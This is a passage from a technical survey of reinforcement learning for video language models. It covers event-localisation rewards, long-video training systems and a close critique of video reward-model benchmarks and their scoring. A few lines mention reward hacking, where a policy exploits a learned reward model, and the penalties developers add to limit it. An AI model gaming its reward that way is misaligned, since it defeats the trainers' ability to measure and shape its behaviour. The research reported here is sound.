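Video-R1 scored 37.1 percent on VSI-Bench with 64 frames, compared with 34.0 percent for GPT-4o. Ten times as many training steps raised the average over the six benchmarks by only half a point. Some of the training questions need no video. Controlled tests in 2026 examined what a policy learns from rewards checked by rule.

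### Locating events with Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1

Finding the start and end of an event suits rule-based rewards particularly well, because a wrong answer can still be close. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write the exact digits of the reference. If an event runs from second 2 to second 4, a model that favours "1.9 to 3.9" incurs a high loss even though the two intervals have an IoU of 0.90. *Time-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results of large video models to this mismatch. These models often did worse at the task than specialised models with a tiny fraction of their parameters. *Beyond Scalar IoU* (2026) credits Time-R1 with introducing verifiable rewards to this task.

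Wang and colleagues thought that plain IoU was too generous to long intervals. If the event fills a 30-second video, a prediction of 10 to 25 seconds has an IoU of 0.5 although both ends are well off. They therefore multiplied IoU by a penalty for each end:

$$r_{\text{tIoU}} = \text{IoU} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{|t_s - t_s'|}{t}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|t_e - t_e'|}{t}\right)$$

Here $t_s$ and $t_e$ are the predicted start and end, $t_s'$ and $t_e'$ the true ones, and $t$ the length of the video. The reward in this example falls to 0.28. The correction matters less in long videos, and in a ten-minute video it would barely change the 0.57 from the earlier example.

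Wang and colleagues chose 2,500 examples of moderate difficulty from the 339,000 available. Easy examples encouraged overfitting, and on the hardest ones the predicted and correct intervals never overlapped, so there was no reward to learn from. After each of five passes over the data, they removed examples on which the model's IoU had risen above 0.7.

On Charades-STA, a test with videos of household activities, Time-R1's best guess had an IoU of at least 0.7 for 35.3 percent of queries, compared with 27.6 percent for the best earlier video-language model that had also not been trained on that dataset. On TVGBench, which the Time-R1 team built from five existing datasets, Time-R1 scored 16.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8 percent. After further training on each dataset's examples, Time-R1 scored 50.1 percent on Charades-STA and 34.0 percent on ActivityNet. EaTR, a much smaller specialised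 model with 9 million parameters, scored lower on Charades-STA, at 44.9 percent, but higher on ActivityNet, at 37.6 percent.

In the simplest training setup, replacing plain IoU with the corrected reward lowered the TVGBench score from 13.2 to 12.9 percent. With several passes over the data, the score was 14.2 percent with plain IoU and 16.4 percent with the corrected reward. Repeated training on hard examples seems to have mattered at least as much as the change in reward.

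In *VideoChat-R1*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) used plain IoU and trained one model on 18,031 examples covering three tasks: locating events, tracking objects, and answering multiple-choice questions while giving the interval that supports the answer. They chose tasks of this kind because data and rules were easier to obtain than for complex video reasoning. In the table, the supervised scores come from separate models, each trained on a single task, and all scores are percentages.

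| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | VideoChat-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charades-STA, mean IoU | 29.0 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| ActivityNet, mean IoU (not in training) | 21.1 | 20.6 | 36.6 |
| GOT-10k object tracking, mean overlap | 12.6 | 41.8 | 43.8 |
| NExT-GQA, mean IoU of supporting interval | 15.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| NExT-GQA, answer accuracy | 59.5 | 64.8 | 70.6 |

The largest gains came on the tasks used in training. VideoChat-R1 gained only about one point on three general benchmarks, including the short videos of Video-MME. By contrast, two of the models given supervised fine-tuning on a single task lost 11 to 12 points on those short videos, and the model fine-tuned on Charades-STA could no longer answer ordinary questions properly.

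Such a collapse suggests that the supervised baseline was weak. Wang and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. On ActivityNet, mean IoU was 16.3 percent before training, 15.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 25.9 percent after LoRA and 29.2 percent after reinforcement learning. In a controlled comparison on a different task, Sadhu and Cooper found that supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

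An experiment in *VideoChat-R1* suggests that a policy can get better at answering questions without getting much better at finding the relevant moment in the video. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the answer, NExT-GQA accuracy rose from 59.5 to 70.2 percent, but the mean IoU of the supporting interval rose only from 15.4 to 16.2 percent. Adding a reward for the interval raised its IoU to 35.1 percent and left accuracy at 68.7 percent.

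Written reasoning did not always help. VideoChat-R1 located events on Charades-STA slightly better when it answered directly (mean IoU of 60.8 percent) than when it reasoned first (59.9 percent), but reasoning raised accuracy on Video-MME's short videos from 72.2 to 74.2 percent. *Temporal-Aware Reasoning Optimization for Video Temporal Grounding* (2026) points out that the usual reward, which combines IoU and format, gives no credit for the quality of the reasoning. Later methods also reward the intermediate steps.

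### Many responses to one long video

GRPO multiplies the computation needed to train on long videos. According to *Scaling RL to Long Videos*, each training step typically generates 8 to 16 responses to a prompt, and a simple implementation would encode the same video dozens of times. The paper's NVIDIA-led team built a training system, MR-SP, and used it to train LongVILA-R1.

In its first stage, MR-SP encodes the frames once and stores the encodings for all the responses. The second stage splits the language model's long input sequence equally across the GPUs, because both the policy and the reference policy have to process all of it to compute token probabilities.

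The team timed the forward computation on eight A100 GPUs, with five responses per prompt. At 512 frames, the complete system was up to 2.1 times as fast as ordinary training. Storing the encoded frames without splitting the sequence also saved time, but the GPUs ran out of memory beyond 512 frames. The complete system, which does both, reached 1,024 frames in the test. The team also reports training on 3,600 frames, or one frame per second of an hour-long video, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

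LongVILA-R1-7B scored 65.1 percent on Video-MME without subtitles, compared with 60.1 percent for the model it started from. It gained 10.8 points on Perception Test, a benchmark of basic video skills, but the extra training data included questions from that dataset. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the team's own benchmark from 58.1 to 60.2 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.9 percent. The trained version's advantage over the original small model was negligible with 16 frames and reached about four points with 512, so the ability to train on long inputs appears to matter.

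To make the answer keys, an 8-billion-parameter model captioned each ten-second clip, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote questions, reasoning and answers from the captions. This took about 80,000 H100 GPU-hours. Any errors in the captions carry over into the keys, as in the caption-based methods of 2024.

When all the responses share one set of frames, they can also all miss the decisive event, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. *FrameGRPO* (2026) gives different responses different samples of frames, which makes it more likely that some include the evidence. This complicates reusing the encoded frames, though a system could still encode a larger pool once and draw each sample from it.

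### What developers disclose

Developers of large models say little about video in their reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes about 30,000 questions with rule-based rewards, covering mathematics, coding, logic, visual grounding and visual puzzles. It names no video task among these, or in the later stage that combines rules with AI judges. The supervised data includes video clips up to two hours long, and the examples of worked reasoning used before reinforcement learning also include video. Reinforcement learning may therefore improve some of Qwen3-VL's video ability only indirectly, through skills practised on text and images.

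Similarly, the rule-based tasks in ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) all use images: science problems, object locations, visual instructions, puzzles, and a game of spotting the differences between two pictures. ByteDance limited prompts in reinforcement learning to 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the input that Wei and colleagues allowed their video judges. Two of its precautions would also suit video. The team removed science questions that a model could answer from text or captions alone, and it turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones so that guessing would earn less reward.

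For general prompts, ByteDance used a reward model trained on data in which people ranked responses and marked problems such as invented details. The model compares two responses in both orders to offset position bias. The team avoided preference pairs made by inserting deliberate errors, because reward models tend to learn the traces of editing. Several of the video methods that build pairs this way run the same risk. The policy's KL penalty was small for prompts graded by the reward model and zero for those graded by rules, since reward hacking was mainly a concern with the reward model.

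The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, is much more specific about video. After general reinforcement learning, the team ran a separate stage on about 31,000 video examples. They used IoU to grade the location of events, and synthetic videos with exactly known contents to check counting, timing and order by rule. A language model graded detailed captions for accuracy, coverage, temporal order and invented content. The stage raised scores on general video benchmarks by about one percentage point, close to VideoChat-R1's gain from a smaller set of tasks.

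### Questions without an answer key

Captions are hard to check by rule because two accurate descriptions of the same video may share few words and mention different details. In a separate captioning experiment, Li and colleagues therefore used Qwen2.5-72B to split the reference caption into events and count how many of them the generated caption included. A caption that covers four of five events gets a reward of 0.8, and inventing an extra event does not lower the reward. The method nevertheless raised precision from 33.8 to 45.4 percent and recall from 27.9 to 33.1 percent on Dream-1k, a captioning benchmark. Li and colleagues were surprised by this result and called the reward not entirely rigorous.

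Helpfulness and safety are harder to check against an answer key. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, uses overlap or distance to grade tasks such as pointing at objects, but uses a learned pairwise reward model for open-ended responses, with penalties from other models to limit reward hacking. If someone films a smoking frying pan and asks what to do, a rule can check whether the response contains a warning, but string matching can't judge whether the warning fits what is happening in the kitchen or whether the person could act on it in time.

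## The first large benchmark of video reward models, 2025

Where no rule can grade a response, training relies on a reward model, and the policy learns from that model's mistakes as readily as from its correct judgements. Researchers test reward models by giving them preference pairs with known labels and counting how often they pick the better response. By early 2025, such tests were well established for text and images, but almost none existed for video. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which covers text and images, has 5,211 pairs labelled by experts, and the best judges reached 72 percent accuracy on them.

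The two public tests were MM-RLHF-RewardBench, with 10 distinct video questions, and JudgeAnything, with 100. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a sample from the dataset in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 50 annotators scored, ranked and commented on responses to about 30,000 questions, 4,235 of them about videos. Wei and colleagues counted only 25 video pairs in the benchmark. The best published accuracy on those pairs was 88 percent, or 22 of 25, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70 to 96 percent.

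Developers also made their own tests. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced the judge UnifiedReward-Think, used 3,000 pairs from ShareGPTVideo for its test and described the preferences in that dataset as human. However, ChatGPT had scored the answers using captions in the LLaVA-Hound-DPO project, which produced the dataset. A high score on these pairs may therefore show little more than agreement with ChatGPT.

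VideoRewardBench, released in August 2025, was the first large benchmark of video reward models. It has 1,563 pairs of responses about 1,482 videos, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used it to compare 28 models.

### Two benchmarks called Omni-RewardBench

A smaller set of video pairs followed in October 2025 with the first version of *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark covers nine tasks, from answering questions to generating 3D objects, and 443 of its 3,725 pairs concern written answers about a video. Each pair comes with a criterion in plain words. For the question "What did the boy do in the room?", one response lists every step of the tidying and the other says only that he tidied up. One criterion asks for a concrete sequence of actions and another for a brief summary, so the better response depends on what the user wants. Three annotators labelled each pair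 and could call it a tie.

The video pairs hardly separate the judges. With ties included, the best model scored 70.4 percent, GPT-4o 69.3 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B 68.4, with a sampling error of about 2.2 points. Across all the judges, scores on video correlated at 0.82 with scores on text and 0.81 with scores on images. Training one small model on text preferences alone raised its video score from 61.0 to 66.4 percent. The full training mixture, which included no preferences between answers about videos, raised it to 68.9 percent. The video pairs may mostly measure how well a judge reads two responses and applies a criterion.

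Two unrelated benchmarks are named Omni-RewardBench, one by Jin and colleagues and the other by Chan, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Omni-RewardBench*). The latter tests judges that handle text, sound and pictures together. Chan and colleagues checked whether a judge's score predicts performance in actual use, and found a correlation of 0.94 on data similar to the benchmark and 0.72 on different data. VideoRewardBench has no comparable check, so it is only an assumption that a higher score there means a better trained policy.

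### How VideoRewardBench labels its pairs

The questions come from ten existing video benchmarks. Five parts test different abilities, and the source of the label differs between them:

| Part | Pairs | Source of questions | What decided the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form perception | 283 | VCGBench-Diverse | Majority of three annotators |
| Short-form perception | 413 | MVBench, VideoHallucer | Answer key |
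| Knowledge | 238 | MMVU, Video-MMMU, MMWorld | Answer key, with annotators checking the reasoning |
| Reasoning | 278 | VSI-Bench, Video-MME, MMBench-Video | Answer key, with annotators checking the reasoning |
| Safety | 351 | Video-SafetyBench | Automatic safety score, then a majority of three annotators |

For the long-form part, three models drawn at random from a pool of five each wrote a detailed description of every video, which gave three pairs per video. Annotators chose the better description in each pair and rated how much better it was. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues dropped ties and pairs without a majority. If a question still had several pairs, they removed the one with the clearest difference and kept one of the others at random. Two of the five models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-Video-72B, were later among the judges, so a preference for their own writing could have affected their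 scores.

Each response in a short-form pair is only a letter, "yes" or "no". The correct answer is the chosen response and a wrong answer is the rejected one. No annotator took part.

For knowledge and reasoning, one of three commercial models answered each question ten times. The team discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct response with an incorrect one for each remaining question. Three annotators read the reasoning in the correct response, and the team removed the pair if any of them found a serious flaw.

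This check did not catch every lucky guess. In one published example, a video shows a metal reacting with water, and the options include lithium, sodium and potassium. The chosen response says that potassium reacts most vigorously, then picks sodium, the correct answer, because it is common in school demonstrations. The rejected response picks potassium because the reaction looks violent, which is wrong but is at least an attempt to use the video.

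Answer keys determined the labels of 929 pairs in total, or 59 percent. Human preference determined the labels only in the long-form part. Chosen responses average 103 words and rejected ones 105, so a judge gains no general advantage by preferring longer text.

The team also removed every video longer than ten minutes, and 60 percent of the remaining videos last a minute or less. In the short-form, knowledge and reasoning parts, it dropped questions that a strong model could answer without the video, then those that Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, answered correctly with the video. It applied neither filter to the long-form and safety parts, which total 634 pairs.

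### The scores of 28 judges

Generative judges compared the two responses in random order. For discriminative and semi-scalar models, the higher score counted as the verdict. The table gives the accuracy of twelve of the 28, in percent:

| Judge | Long-form | Short-form | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 55.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
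| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.0 | 48.4 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 82.9 | 63.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 72.4 | 43.8 | 55.9 | 56.5 | 88.0 | 63.0 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 65.7 | 49.2 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 80.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 50.8 | 58.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.2 | 37.5 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 80.1 | 54.6 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 73.5 | 51.3 | 56.3 | 52.2 | 38.7 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.9 | 48.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 | 44.7 | 53.3 |
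| MM-RLHF-Reward | 59.4 | 37.0 | 44.1 | 52.2 | 65.2 | 51.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 61.5 | 7.8 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 43.2 |
| R1-Reward | 36.0 | 40.0 | 37.8 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 39.0 |
| Flex-Judge | 35.0 | 35.1 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 30.2 | 34.6 |

LLaVA-Critic, R1-Reward and Flex-Judge are open generative models trained specifically as judges. Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward are discriminative. MM-RLHF-Reward is the only semi-scalar model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained it to write critiques using annotators' comments, which GPT-4o had expanded because the originals were too short to be of much use for training.

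For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.636$ and $n = 1563$, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points. The top three models differ by 0.6 points, or about nine pairs, so they are tied. GPT-4o is clearly behind them, although the abstract of *VideoRewardBench* names it as the top-performing model. Within a single part of the benchmark, the standard error is two to three points.

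The judges also received different numbers of frames, so the ranking compares whole set-ups rather than models alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 20 frames, GPT-4o got 50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got one per second, or 120 for a two-minute video. InternVL3-78B got 8 frames and InternVL3-8B got 32, which may be why the larger model scored only 0.7 points higher.

### Judging safety

Scores vary by far the most on the safety part, from 30.2 percent for Flex-Judge to 88.0 percent for LLaVA-Critic-72B. Its questions sound harmless on their own but become harmful when combined with the video. One example is a question about how to develop the device shown. The chosen response declines to help, and the rejected one describes assembling electronic components.

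A judge that ignores the video must choose between a refusal and an attempted answer based only on an innocent question, and it will probably rate the answer higher. That would explain scores below 50 percent. But a judge biased toward refusals also scores well here without using the video. The benchmark can't distinguish such a judge from a careful one because it doesn't pair the same questions with harmless videos, where refusing is the worse response.

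The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.1 percent on safety and the 72-billion-parameter version 44.7 percent, although the larger model did better on each of the other four parts. The smaller model is unlikely to understand dangerous videos better, so these results suggest that safety scores depend heavily on a model's behavioral tendencies.

The tie at the top of the overall ranking is also due to the safety pairs. On the other 1,212 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9 percent, about six points above any other judge. IXC-2.5-Reward came second with 57.7 percent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57.5, and LLaVA-Critic-72B fell to 55.8. These figures are a better guide than the published total to how well a judge grades answers to ordinary questions about videos.

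### Worse than a coin toss

Random guessing gets 50 percent right, but eight of the 28 judges scored lower than that overall, and 23 scored lower on short-form perception. Position bias can't explain this, because a judge that always picks the first response is still right half the time when the order is random.

Missing verdicts can. To read a generative judge's output, the team first used a program and then, if that failed, a commercial model, which could classify the output as a preference, a tie or no valid verdict. Ties and invalid outputs do not match the label, so they count as errors. If a judge gives no usable verdict on a share $u$ of the pairs and is right on a share $a$ of the rest, its accuracy is

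$$A = (1 - u)\,a$$

Phi-3.5-Vision scored 7.8 percent on short-form perception and between 50 and 62 percent on everything else, so the low score probably reflects a lack of usable verdicts. If its usable verdicts were right half the time, it gave one on only about 16 percent of the short-form pairs.

The published scores do not separate ties and invalid outputs from wrong choices, and how these are counted can change a ranking. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a test of judges for generated video, reports results with and without ties counted as errors. One judge, VisionReward, moves from seventh place to second when ties are not counted as errors. Another, LiFT, rated 61 percent of pairs as ties and was right on 50.7 percent of the rest, so its accuracy is roughly 20 percent if ties count as errors.

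Some judges, however, do score the wrong response higher more often than the right one. A model that outputs a number for each response always gives a verdict, barring an exact tie, yet MM-RLHF-Reward scored 37.0 percent on short-form perception, more than five standard errors below chance, and IXC-2.5-Reward scored 38.7 percent on safety, about four standard errors below. IXC-2.5-Reward probably did so poorly because it favors answers over refusals. The low short-form scores result from how the team selected the questions.

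### Questions that one model got wrong

Every short-form question in the benchmark is one that Qwen2-VL-7B answered incorrectly. The 100 questions from VideoHallucer are yes-or-no questions, so the rejected response is always the answer Qwen2-VL-7B gave. The more often a judge agrees with Qwen2-VL-7B on these questions, the lower it scores.

Take a judge $J$ that answers the yes-or-no question for itself and picks the matching response, and let $Q$ be the model used for filtering. The judge's accuracy on the questions that survive is

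$$P(J \text{ right} \mid Q \text{ wrong}) = \frac{P(J \text{ right}) - P(\text{both right})}{1 - P(Q \text{ right})}$$

Suppose the judge and the filter are each right on 70 percent of the original questions, and only the questions the filter gets wrong are kept. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 49 percent of the original questions, and the judge is right on 70 percent of those kept. If their errors overlap so that both are right on 58 percent, the judge is right on only 40 percent of those kept. A fairly good judge can therefore score below chance because it makes many of the same errors as the filter.

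The filter that removed questions answerable without video also lowers the scores of judges that guess from the wording, because it took out the cases where such guesses are correct. This effect is desirable, unlike the penalty for resembling one particular model.

It is unclear how much filtering the questions with Qwen2-VL-7B changed the ranking. Qwen2-VL-72B, from the same family, scored 38.0 percent on short-form perception, and LLaVA-Video-7B, which uses a Qwen2 language model, scored 32.4. IXC-2.5-Reward, also a small model but from a different family, scored 51.3. But UnifiedReward-Think scored 53.3 percent, and it also uses a Qwen2 language model. Multiple-choice questions weaken the effect because the wrong option in the pair may not be the one Qwen2-VL-7B picked. Filtering the original questions with several unrelated models and comparing the rankings would show how much the choice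 of filter matters.

### Asking the same judge nine times

In a separate analysis, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues sampled up to nine verdicts per pair from each judge, swapping the two responses in half of them, and took the majority. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 10.6 points between one verdict and nine. LLaVA-Critic-7B gained 6.7 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 5.5, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained only 0.9. Discriminative models return the same score every time, so running them again can't change their verdict. Voting did not help MM-RLHF-Reward, but adding up its scores from seven runs raised its accuracy from 54.5 to 56.5 percent.

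Majority voting amplifies a judge's existing tendency to be right or wrong on a pair. If the judge picks the right response with a probability of 0.6, the majority of nine votes is right with a probability of 0.73. If it starts at 0.4, the probability falls to 0.27. For a judge with a probability of 0.6 on 70 percent of pairs and 0.4 on the rest, voting would raise overall accuracy from 54 to 59 percent but make the judge wrong more often on the second group.

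The gains from voting look larger than they are because they were measured against a single verdict sampled at temperature 1.0, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The fair baseline is a single verdict at temperature 0, the setting used for the main results, where the model always picks the most probable token. With nine votes at temperature 1.0, LLaVA-Critic-72B still scored below its own temperature 0 baseline. It exceeded that baseline only with all nine votes at temperature 0.5.

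*VL-RewardBench*, an earlier benchmark of 1,250 image pairs, found that taking a vote over repeated verdicts did not help judges without special training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's sampling settings, a temperature of 0.2 and a rule that kept only the most probable tokens. These settings make the verdicts nearly identical, so a vote among them adds little.

Repetition is expensive in training. With nine votes each, the 28 pairwise comparisons among eight GRPO responses become 252 judgements.

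### From one frame to 64

Six judges were also tested with between 1 and 64 frames. LLaVA-Critic-72B's accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, so nearly all of its advantage over chance came from the additional frames. The two Qwen2.5-VL models gained less. Skywork-VL Reward's accuracy fluctuated with few frames and then stabilized.

MM-RLHF-Reward's score dipped slightly at first and then stayed level. A judge that does about as well with one frame as with 64 is probably relying on the responses, or on what a single picture shows. Scoring the same pairs with no frames would separate these possibilities and show how many pairs a judge can get right from the wording alone. Removing questions that can be answered without the video doesn't guarantee that judging the pairs requires it, since two written responses contain far more clues than the question does.

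On safety, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell by six points as the number of frames rose from 2 to 64. The drop amounts to about 21 pairs, so part of it may be chance. But if the model had been using the video to recognise danger, more frames should have helped it. The judges with special training did improve with more frames.

### A failure to transfer that did not repeat

In *VideoRewardBench*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning does not necessarily help a judge transfer to a new medium. R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think both reason at length before giving a verdict, and both were trained with reinforcement learning. R1-Reward was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge images, through supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It does well on image benchmarks but scored 15.6 points below its base model on video. UnifiedReward-Think scored 0.8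 points below its base. LLaVA-Critic, which was fine-tuned on image critiques without reinforcement learning, scored 1.9 points above its base at 7 billion parameters and 5.4 points above at 72 billion.

Flex-Judge did worst, scoring 20 points below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning because it was trained on written judgements of text, and Wei and colleagues list it as a supervised fine-tuned model. That leaves two judges trained with reinforcement learning. The drop in score for one was smaller than the sampling error, so the argument depends on the other, R1-Reward.

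R1-Reward's results under repeated judging already gave reason to doubt that it was unable to judge video. Nine votes raised its score by 14.3 points, more than for any other judge with a reported gain, and with 21 votes it roughly matched its base model. Voting would not have corrected a consistent preference for wrong responses, so its single verdicts were apparently erratic or unusable.

In April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, ran the benchmark again, following each judge's official instructions. They report the macro average, the plain mean of the five part scores:

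| Judge | Macro average, 2025 | Macro average, 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 68.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| R1-Reward | 38.4 | 61.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 54.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.9 | 55.3 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 56.9 | 14.7 |

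In the rerun, R1-Reward scored almost six points above its base model, so its training on images did transfer to video. The cause of its low score in 2025 is unknown but was very likely something in the set-up. Flex-Judge was not in the rerun, but Wei and colleagues included both models in VURB, a 2026 benchmark. VURB takes eight votes on each item and counts a tie as an error, so random voting would score about 36 percent. R1-Reward scored 49.8 percent and Flex-Judge 37.3, close to chance, which suggests that Flex-Judge's failure is real.

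LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 1.4 percent on safety, or about five correct pairs out of 351, while guessing would get about 175 right. Yang and colleagues attributed the model's poor result to training on images alone, but that can hardly explain a score so far below chance. On another video test in the same paper, where a judge has to find the best of four responses and guessing gives 25 percent, the model scored 40.2 percent. Invalid verdicts are again the most likely explanation for the safety score.

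Most of the other totals agree to within three points, but the category scores behind them can differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70.7 to 47.7 percent on long-form perception but rose by about seven points on both short-form perception and knowledge, which left its average almost unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained ten points on short-form perception and lost almost eleven on safety. Claims about a particular judge's strengths, including those above about safety, are therefore less reliable than its total score.

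The leading judges of the 2025 ranking are now several generations old. In the rerun, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied with each other and scored four to five points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 did best on safety, at 84.6 percent, and worst on short-form perception, at 57.4 percent. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B and some much smaller reward models trained for the task also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have successors too, so the best judges of late 2026 can probably score above 68 percent.

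## Reward models trained on video preferences, 2026

Few of the specialised judges tested in 2025 had trained on many preferences between answers about videos, because little such data existed. One way around the shortage is to add data from related tasks. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained a single 7-billion-parameter judge, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 samples from four tasks: judging written answers about images, written answers about videos, generated images and generated videos. It can score one output or pick the better of two.

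The training data for answers about videos are 17,000 pairs of answers from ShareGPTVideo and the 34,000 individual scores for those answers. ChatGPT produced these scores and the labels of the 1,000 test samples from ShareGPTVideo, although the group calls its collection human preference data.

The main claim is that the four tasks help one another. These are the accuracies on answers about videos:

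| What the judge learned to grade | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 48.2% |
| Generated images | 55.8% |
| Answers about images | 61.5% |
| Generated videos | 62.7% |
| Answers about videos | 74.2% |
| Answers about videos, with as many training steps as the full model | 75.5% |
| Answers about videos and images | 76.6% |
| Answers about videos, and generated videos | 78.6% |
| All four | 84.0% |

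Longer training explains little of the final gain, since extra passes over the video answers added only 1.3 points. But a model learns less from repeated samples than from fresh ones, so this control cannot separate the benefit of varied tasks from the benefit of more data. The base model also started at chance, and part of what it learned from grading generated images may have been how to compare two things and give a verdict. In a smaller experiment, the model scored 73.0 percent after training on 10,000 samples from each task, almost as high as with all 51,000 samples of video answers alone. Other tasks may therefore replace much of the scarce data, though the group did not report the score for 10,000 video samples alone.

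### Learning to judge from text

Text preferences are far more plentiful than visual ones. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, used them for most of a judge's training, in a method from March 2026. The judge reasons in writing before it names the better response, and GRPO rewards the right verdict and the right format. Training has three stages:

1. The model imitates 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons, then practises on 400,000 text pairs that have only a label. Its vision encoder stays frozen.
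2. GPT-5 captions the images and videos in about 19,400 visual pairs, and the model judges those pairs from the captions. It then learns to reproduce its own best reasoning, together with the caption, from the image or video itself.
3. The model practises on about 20,000 pairs with the real images and videos. Only 2,343 of them concern answers about videos.

In the second stage, the model also receives a small reward for naming the kind of task. One example in six comes from the text stage, to preserve what the model learned there. To find the model's best reasoning, the team samples several verdicts per pair, keeps those that agree with the majority, and takes the one with the highest confidence.

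With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the full procedure reached 85.5 percent on ShareGPTVideo. A generative judge trained only on the visual pairs reached 80.6 percent, and a discriminative one 74.5 percent. The team removed individual stages only in a test on images, so it is unknown how much of the 4.9-point gain over the generative judge comes from text. In the image test, removing the text stage lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 68.8 percent, and removing the final stage lowered it to 72.6 percent. The judge trained only on visual pairs scored 66.6 percent, so text and captions contributed more to accuracy on images than the real pictures did.

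The video result calls for caution because ShareGPTVideo supplied both the training pairs and the test. GPT-4o agreed with ShareGPTVideo's labels only 54.7 percent of the time, so a small model that agrees with them 85.5 percent of the time has probably learned to imitate ChatGPT's grading as well as to judge answers. Scores on this test also vary between papers. UnifiedReward scores 84.0 percent in its own paper but 72.6 percent in the comparison table of *MSRL*.

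### VURB and VUP-35K

In May 2026, Wei and colleagues built a benchmark and a training set from questions with answer keys, so they needed little human labelling and no judgments from ChatGPT. The benchmark, VURB, has 2,100 pairs about 440 videos. General questions make up 38 percent of the pairs, reasoning questions 41 percent and questions about long videos 21 percent.

Five models, three of them versions of Qwen3-VL, generated reasoning and a final answer for each question. A small text model checked the final answers against the key. The team dropped questions that all the models got right or all got wrong, then paired one correct response with one incorrect response that differed in length by less than 25 percent. Responses average 1,143 tokens, about eleven times as many as in VideoRewardBench, because current models reason at length before they answer.

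A judge can do well on VURB by answering the question itself and picking the response with the matching answer, without following any of that reasoning. The benchmark therefore measures question answering as well as judging. Its 2,100 pairs also average almost five per video, which makes the scores less precise than they would be if the pairs were unrelated.

The training set, VUP-35K, was labeled from answer keys, without annotators. Two 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL attempted each question four times, and a larger Qwen3-VL model discarded attempts whose reasoning did not support their answer. About 31,000 pairs use questions from Video-R1's training data, and 4,000 use training questions from Video-Holmes, a benchmark of complex video reasoning. Some of the Video-R1 questions can be answered without the video, so a judge trained on them could learn to prefer whichever answer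 sounds more plausible. Dropping the questions that every attempt got right probably removes the easiest of these.

Wei and colleagues added 210,000 existing image pairs and trained two reward models from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, again with the vision encoder frozen. VideoDRM is a discriminative model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss for three passes over the data. VideoGRM is a generative model that compares two responses, and it was trained using GRPO with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct response and 0 otherwise.

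### Why a coin flip scores 36 percent

A pairwise judge sees each VURB pair $N$ times, with the two responses in random order, and has to pick the correct one in more than half of the trials. A tie therefore counts as an error. If the judge picks the correct response with probability $p$ in each trial, its chance of passing that pair is

$$A_N(p) = \sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

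For a coin flip, $p = 0.5$ and the formula reduces to

$$A_N(0.5) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \binom{N}{N/2}\,2^{-N}\right)$$

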